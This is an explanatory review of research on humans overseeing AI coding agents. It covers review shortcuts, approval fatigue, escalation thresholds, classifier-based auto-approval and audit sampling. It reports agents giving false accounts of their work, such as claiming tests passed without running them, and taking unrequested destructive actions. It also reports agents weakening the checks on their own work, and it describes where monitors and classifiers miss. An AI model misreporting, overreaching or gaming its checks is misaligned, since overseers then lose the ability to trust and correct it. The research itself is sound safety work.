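For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits for the agent in advance, planning the job with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work. Most had split their projects into small jobs that the agent finished quickly, so they waited for the result.

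They described four shortcuts for reviewing that result:

- Judging the work by the plan. One developer read the plan and the outcome but ignored everything in between.
- Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- Glancing over the code, the agent's reasons or its list of changes for anything odd.
- Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

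The developers used these shortcuts only for some work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces.

The silent-defect experiment shows how relying on tests can go wrong. Several developers recognised that passing a poor test means little. The risk is greater when the agent writes both the code and the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such tests are not independent evidence, and that users have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. For example, if an agent writes code on the mistaken assumption that refunds should not affect the total, it may write a test based on the same assumption.

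One developer gave the same job to two different agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Agreement between two agents is better evidence than a single agent's answer, provided the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

People may describe themselves in interviews as more careful than they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. At the time of the interviews, in July and August 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small jobs. Longer jobs would make reading every line harder and the shortcuts more tempting.

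### What agents' reports leave out

Judging an agent's work by its plan assumes that the agent followed the plan, and relying on its final report assumes that the report is accurate. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined both assumptions by comparing each agent's plan and last message with the log of its actions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects.

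On average, the last message referred to 9% of the actions in the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 when asked to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

A low figure may not be a fault, because the measure counts a file search the same as a deleted database, and a report that leaves out forty searches may be better for it. The researchers also compared the log of the whole session with only the agent's last message, so work that the agent had reported earlier counted as omitted. Still, someone who reads only that message learns very little about how the agent got its result. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an incomplete report is only a weak warning sign.

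False claims are more serious than omissions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. A reviewer can check these two claims quickly by searching the log for a command that runs the tests or sends the changes. A claim like "the bug is fixed" takes more work to check, because the reviewer must decide what would count as evidence.

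The study does not show how common false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to classify many of the claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had classified 66 of those claims as supported by the log, but the human coder found support for only 36. Because of this gap, they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. An organisation that wants an AI to check agents' reports should test it against human judgement in the same way.

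Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. To see whether reports hide such departures, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of simple actions and calculated

repair = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

where actions must occur in the same order to match. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads the code and edits it twice but never runs the tests, and then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. Both reported actions match the plan, but only the edit matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

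The median score was zero, and 39% of sessions scored above zero. Scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, which the researchers interpret as reports drifting back towards abandoned plans. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score cannot be positive. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it looks, but it gives reviewers no reason to treat a report that matches the plan as confirmation that the agent followed it.

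### Finding choices the agent did not mention

Instead of reading the whole record, a reviewer could have a second AI look for choices that the agent made without telling anyone. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for such monitors called AgentMonBench. It has three sets of 100 software cases:

- Unstated requirements. The researchers deleted a few requirements from the instructions for a finished program. The monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the remaining instructions don't settle.
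- Silent changes. They altered five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its instructions but still passed the existing tests. The monitor has to find the alterations.
- Choices that users objected to. These come from real SWE-chat sessions. The monitor sees the record up to the moment before the user objected, and has to identify the choice and the evidence for it.

They also propose organising the record before the monitor reads it. A conventional program, with no AI involved, groups related pieces of evidence. For a session, it links what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent then told the user. For code, it links a condition, an operation and a result. It then connects related groups and gives the monitor the parts relevant to the task, with each piece still linked to its source.

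All eight language models found evidence more reliably with this method. In the real sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the ordinary record and in 37% to 61% with the organised version. Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the ordinary records to 42% on the longest third. The organised version raised the average for the longest third to about 53%.

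For silent changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. A reviewer who is given the right lines of code with a wrong explanation may dismiss a real problem.

The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply. In another, a new method had beaten an older one after receiving a larger search budget. Codex mentioned the key problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. These are demonstrations on selected tasks, so they don't show how often the method would succeed in ordinary work.

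AgentMonBench measures what a monitor finds, not whether a person then makes a better decision. The real sessions include only choices that a user noticed and objected to, so they leave out choices that no user noticed, which could matter more. A monitor must also avoid flagging too many harmless choices, because an agent makes dozens of small decisions and a reviewer who has to confirm each one saves no time.

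### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better displays will not be enough. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people who supervise agents for a long time lose the attention and skill the job requires. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast and complicated process, and approve actions, often so many that they stop reading the requests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have maintained their skills. This extends Bainbridge's argument about factories and flight decks to users of AI agents.

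Mitchell and colleagues add that the process could reinforce itself. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce it, and their users will scrutinise them even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval counts as success. They present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

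The evidence that oversight itself causes lasting harm is indirect. It comes largely from older research on automation, studies of people who use AI to write or solve problems, and developers' own accounts of boredom and fading skills. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with AI agents and the number of silent defects they fixed, but their study of 36 people could easily have missed one. Finding out whether reviewers' skills decline would require testing the same people repeatedly over months.

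Mitchell and colleagues group their proposals under six headings:

- Friction: reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question before approving something important.
- Decision design: people approve only what needs human judgement, see related changes together, and leave mechanical checks to software.
- Monitoring of reviewers: the organisation looks for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
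- Training: reviewers regularly do the work without AI and learn which errors to expect.
- Workload: reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long jobs.
- Roles: reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving the work, and have no targets that reward speed.

Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance instead of improving oversight. Friction also had mixed results in the meal experiment and the heart-sound trial.

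They also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Nor do they accept that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that some failures will remain because people disagree about what they want, and that training on human approval cannot correct an agent if the people approving its work have stopped paying attention.

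Breaks and lighter workloads could help a reviewer who is too tired to think of a good test, but not one who wouldn't think of it even when rested. In the silent-defect study, most people who failed had done an extra check and still had no evidence that could expose the fault. The proposals that address this most directly are to train reviewers on which errors to expect and to ask them what assumption an approval depends on. For the billing program, a useful answer would have been that the code handles refunds correctly, which a reviewer could then test with a single refund.

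## Deciding which actions are sent to a person

Mitchell and colleagues want people to approve only the actions that need human judgement, which requires a way to pick those actions out. Escalation means sending an action or a case to a person instead of letting the system decide alone. Typically, software gives each action a risk score and escalates every action that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold sends more of the dangerous actions to a reviewer, but the reviewer also has more to read and may catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions they see.

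### A day of 1,000 actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and ten of them are dangerous. The organisation can send the reviewer the 20 riskiest actions, the 100 riskiest, or all 1,000. The numbers below are invented.

| Actions sent | Dangerous actions among them | Hit rate | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 14 | 244 |
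| 100 | 9 | 70% | 6.3 | 3.7 | 91 | 276 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 990 | 1,390 |

Sending 100 actions instead of 20 adds three dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 2.1 of them. But the hit rate on the first six dangerous actions drops from 90% to 70%, so the reviewer catches 1.2 fewer of them and the net gain is only 0.9. Sending every action adds one more dangerous action but lowers the hit rate so much that the reviewer catches 4.3 fewer in total, making it the least safe policy here.

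The last column adds 50 for each dangerous action that goes ahead and 1 for each harmless action that interrupts the reviewer. With these weights, sending 20 actions is best. Sending 100 catches 0.9 more dangerous actions but interrupts the reviewer with 77 more harmless ones, so it is better than sending 20 only if missing a dangerous action is more than about 86 times as bad as a harmless interruption.

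For a single action, with p as the chance that it is dangerous, escalation pays if

p × hit rate × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a dangerous action is 50 times as bad as sending a safe one for review, a perfect reviewer should see every action that is more than 2% likely to be dangerous. The threshold rises to 2.8% for a reviewer who catches 70% of the dangerous actions they see, and to 9.1% for one who catches 20%. A tired reviewer should therefore get fewer cases. This rule still sends too many, because it ignores that each extra case makes the reviewer less likely to catch danger in the others.

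### A model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A language model scored most of the actions for risk from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the clear cases. Turan varied the threshold for sending an action to a person.

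Turan first worked out the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires. The penalty was 50 for letting a "block" action run, 5 for letting a "needs approval" action run, and 1 for interrupting the reviewer with a safe action. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because some dangerous actions had very low risk scores. That result depends on the chosen penalties and on a set of actions that Turan deliberately made hard to judge.

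The simulated reviewer who tires has a hit rate of

1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity)

and the rate never falls below 20%. Up to their capacity, reviewers catch everything. Forty reviews later, they catch one dangerous action in five. The table counts an action as dangerous if it needed approval or should have been blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
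|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from real people, so the table shows what would follow if reviewers tired this way. The best shares would also be far too high for ordinary work, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, while most of what an agent does in a normal day is harmless.

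A risk score also depends on whose idea of risk it reflects. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but an organisation has to settle these differences before it can judge whether its threshold is too high.

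### What Claude Code's users approve

The best evidence on how people handle a stream of approval requests comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post put the figure at 93%.

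A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably routine, but suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the rejection rates for plans and requests are not directly comparable.

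Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two per cent had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

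### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

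The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have caught 943.

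Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, and the rarity of dangerous commands probably lowered the testers' catch rate from the start. But testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had time to tire. With a hit rate of 17%, the reviewer in the invented day would catch only one of the six dangerous actions among the 20 riskiest, so no choice of threshold would make that reviewer effective.

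There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if customers adopt auto mode, and its account of the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so under the checking rule they had little reason to read carefully. People protecting their own files might do much better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

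Anthropic then looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

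This comparison reflects ordinary work more closely than the experiment does, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or different habits. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will differ even if the two modes are equally safe.

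### The classifier's own errors

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports how often the classifier was wrong. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

| | Quick filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
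| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

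In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Its later article still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

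Since then, the safety organisation Apollo Research has tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic has used the results to improve it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had worked from some of them, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that the company never saw.

On the invented day, a classifier with the earlier error rates would block 8.3 of the ten dangerous actions and about four of the 990 harmless ones. That is better than the reviewer did at any threshold. A person would still be useful if they could catch some of the 1.7 dangerous actions it misses, but the classifier doesn't indicate which ones those are.

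### Deciding in advance what to ask

In auto mode, many actions never reach even the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the programmer can inspect them later in the project's version history.
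- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The tiers are based on how much damage an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. Sorting actions this way takes less work than judging each one separately. Anthropic suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot sway it with a persuasive explanation.

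When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user therefore gets far fewer requests, mostly about actions that have already looked risky. An organisation can find out what the tiers let through only by auditing some of the actions nobody reviewed.

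Users could also set the tiers themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and another left the review to a model. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

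The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 less than the group with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

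The people who approved every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to review, more than a third of them for unrequested actions, so they had less time to tire and more reason to expect a problem. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved unrequested actions because they were happy with them, which would not be a mistake.

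### Prompts that reveal too little

People also have less reason to read a request if its text looks the same whether the action is safe or dangerous. Reading it will almost never reveal an error, so under the checking rule it isn't worth the time.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not reveal what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. People who complain publicly are not a representative sample, so these numbers do not show how common each failure is.

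Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative approval requests push people to approve everything. A user who has been interrupted hundreds of times without learning anything will sensibly look for a way to turn the requests off. The user may then approve an informative request without reading it, or never see it.

Developers' accounts fit this explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. If these answers are accurate, people already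 give riskier requests more attention, but they can do this only when the request shows the risk.

One remedy is to ask the user to approve the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent works without interruption, and at the end the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted. YoloFS asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because a leak can't be undone.

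Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the standard set-up's 99% success rate with fewer user interactions. However, the user still has to do a final review, and someone who skims a list of 200 changed files can miss an important change.

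### Learning to defer

A risk score measures how likely the system is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to make both comparisons. One part of the system answers the question and another decides whether to hand it over. In the basic version, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe it, the best rule is to send a case to the expert if

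chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the system's best answer is right

Suppose a system's confidence is 80% on one scan and 60% on another. A doctor would be right 90% of the time on scans like the first but only 55% on scans like the second. A simple confidence threshold would send the second scan to the doctor. Learning to defer would send the first instead, because the doctor is more likely than the system to be right on that scan and less likely to be right on the second.

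To train such a system, developers need examples of the expert's past answers as well as the correct answers. The expert makes the decision themselves instead of approving a request, and the basic version of the system does not account for the time this takes or how tired they are.

### Deferring less as the reviewer tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, added fatigue to the method and called the result FALCON. In their model, a person's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have handled so far. It rises during a warm-up:

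accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n_peak)²

After n_peak cases, it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum:

accuracy = minimum + (peak − minimum) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases, falls to 85% after about 38 cases and 73% after 60, and ends near 70%.

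Every case sent to the person affects how well they do on later ones, so FALCON plans over the whole session. It uses reinforcement learning to choose whether the person or the system handles each case, based on the case itself and how many the person has already done. The developers also set upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. Early in a session, the system can handle a moderately hard case so that the person is available for harder ones later.

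Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets. Averaged over every possible division of work between person and system, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best other method. When the methods could train on the particular fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a person who stayed accurate throughout and by 5 points with one who tired rapidly.

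The people in these tests were simulated. The only human data are a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled for more tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best when Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated expert this curve. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people do not recover until the session ends, so it cannot predict when a break would help.

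The radiologists' hit rate fell much less than the reviewer's in the invented example. If that reviewer still caught 66% of dangerous actions after reading all 1,000 actions, full review would catch 6.6 dangerous actions, slightly more than sending the reviewer only 100. Sending more cases makes a system less safe only if the hit rate falls steeply. The hit rate of Anthropic's testers did fall steeply in relative terms, from 17% to 5%, but they were approving requests while doing another job, whereas the radiologists' job was to read scans.

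An organisation that doesn't know its reviewers' fatigue curve could track their results instead. Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it partly with real answers from three people who had labelled photographs and had each become less accurate at some point. For these three people, the system was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

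Most of that improvement came from learning when each person usually tired. In simulations, hiding the recent results from the system lowered its accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although those results mattered more when the person departed from their usual pattern. The system can learn how well an expert is performing only from cases it sends them, and only if someone later establishes the right answer. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it can't detect their recovery.

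### Limits on each reviewer's workload

Even a reviewer who never tires can handle only a limited number of cases. According to Turan, DeCCaF, a 2024 method from Alves and colleagues, assigns cases within each expert's capacity and weighs the costs of different mistakes, assuming that each expert has a fixed error rate.

A limit on capacity means that cases compete for places. Suppose there is time to review only one of these three invented cases.

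| Case | Chance the system is wrong | Chance the reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 10 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 4% | 50 | 3.0 |

Case C is the best use of the reviewer's time, even though the system is right nine times out of ten there. A rule based on the system's confidence would instead send the reviewer case A, where the system is most likely to be wrong. The reviewer is nearly as likely to be wrong on that case, so the review would achieve little. With several reviewers, the choice also depends on who is best at each kind of case and whether they can take on more work.

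But cases usually arrive at different times. A system that receives case B in the morning has to decide whether to use the reviewer's time on it or save that time for a case like C, which may never arrive.

### An alarm budget for a power grid

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which software agents ran a simulated electricity network and had to choose when to warn a human operator that they expected to lose control. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. An agent regained 1.5 units a day and could save up to three, so it could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait.

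An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the network failed. A later alarm would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not show clearly enough when to act. The best time was 35 minutes before the failure. The agent earned up to 100 points for a well-timed alarm that named the right region, and lost 200 if the network failed without a valid alarm. It also earned 100 for avoiding failure altogether, so it had no reason to cause a blackout just to predict it.

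The two best agents each kept the network running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. Of the eight failures each agent had, the winner gave a valid warning in five and the runner-up in four. The winner sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. It had too little budget for another alarm only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. In one scenario, the runner-up used up its budget more than an hour before the failure and could not warn the operator again. In two others, both agents' last alarms were well timed partly because they had run out of budget and couldn't send another.

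Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when combined with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 when combined with a capable agent. The capable agent could fix many of the overloads, so the rule wasted alarms on problems that were already under control, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee. After they improved the rule, it gave valid warnings in 21 scenarios with the inactive agent and 13 with the capable one. An escalation rule that works well for a poor system may therefore need replacing when the system improves.

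The budget represented human operators' attention, but the researchers chose its size and no operators took part. The competition therefore tested how well agents can ration alarms but did not measure how many alarms a person could handle.

### One radiologist or two

The largest real-world test of routing is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

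According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That alone would reduce the average number of readings per examination from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the actual reduction in reading work was 44.2%. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers.

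| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the trial's best measure of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the true difference could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to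 20%, so the trial showed that the AI system was not unacceptably worse, but it did not prove that the system reduced interval cancers.

The increase in sensitivity therefore came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many there were of each.

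The score is also less reliable for cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the trial's version of the software to past examinations. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that later appeared as interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the cancers that people had already missed would have gone to one reader instead of two. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on the interval cancers.

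The trial tested the whole system, so its results cannot separate the effect of routing from that of the help with detection. The radiologists may have found more cancers because they had more time for the high-risk examinations, because the software pointed out suspicious areas, or both. MASAI used its score more cautiously than most escalation systems do. A low score removed only the second reader, so a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

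## Searching and sampling decisions after the fact

When an organisation escalates only its riskiest decisions, nobody reads the rest before they take effect. An auditor who wants to know what was missed has to go back to the log, which is usually too long to read in full. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes 6,390 attempts by AI agents at computer security exercises, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words.

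The auditor can read a random sample of the decisions or read from the top of a list ranked by software. Random sampling can show roughly how common bad decisions are. Ranking can uncover an unfamiliar problem much sooner, but it does not show how often the problem occurs.

### The chance of finding anything

Suppose a share p of decisions are bad and the reviewer's hit rate is s. The chance that a randomly chosen decision is bad and the reviewer catches it is p × s, or ps. After n decisions,

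chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

This treats the choices as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the log. The table shows the results when one decision in a thousand is bad.

| Decisions read | Reviewer who catches every error | Reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

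At this rate, a log of 50,000 decisions would contain 50 bad ones, but a reviewer who catches half of the errors they read would probably find none in 1,000 decisions. Halving the hit rate doubles the reading needed for the same chance of a find. If only one decision in a million were bad, this reviewer would need to read about six million to have a 95% chance of finding one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit in tests of language models, where direct sampling preserves the true frequency of behaviours but yields too few rare ones to measure.

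### What it means to find nothing

An auditor who finds nothing can still work out how common bad decisions might be. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a sample of this size would have only a 5% chance of producing no finds:

(1 − ps)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − ps) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When ps is small, ln(1 − ps) is close to −ps, so

upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If the true rate were above this limit, at least 95% of samples this size would have contained at least one find. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

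Doctors use the version that assumes a perfect hit rate, 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they have not yet seen a particular complication. If 100 patients have had an operation without the complication, its true risk could still be as high as 3%. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

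A surgeon is likely to notice a disastrous complication, but a reviewer can easily miss a bad decision. Assuming that reviewers catch every bad decision makes the log look safer than the evidence supports. The limits below apply when a reviewer has checked 1,000 decisions and found no bad ones.

| Hit rate | Upper limit on the share of bad decisions | Bad decisions this allows among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
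| 100% | 0.3% | 150 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 13.6% | 2.2% | 1,100 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. When a reviewer finds no errors in a sample, the result puts an upper limit only on the product ps, so the auditor cannot tell whether the log has few errors or the reviewer missed them. The auditor needs a separate estimate of s, for example from seeded errors.

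The same caution applies when the reviewer is a language model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model as a judge to look for coding agents that weakened the checks on their own work without permission. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate of severe cases was 0.0% after rounding. If the judge flagged none, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.08% for a judge that catches every severe case and 0.16% for one that catches half. Transluce had refined the judge mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made it miss more real ones.

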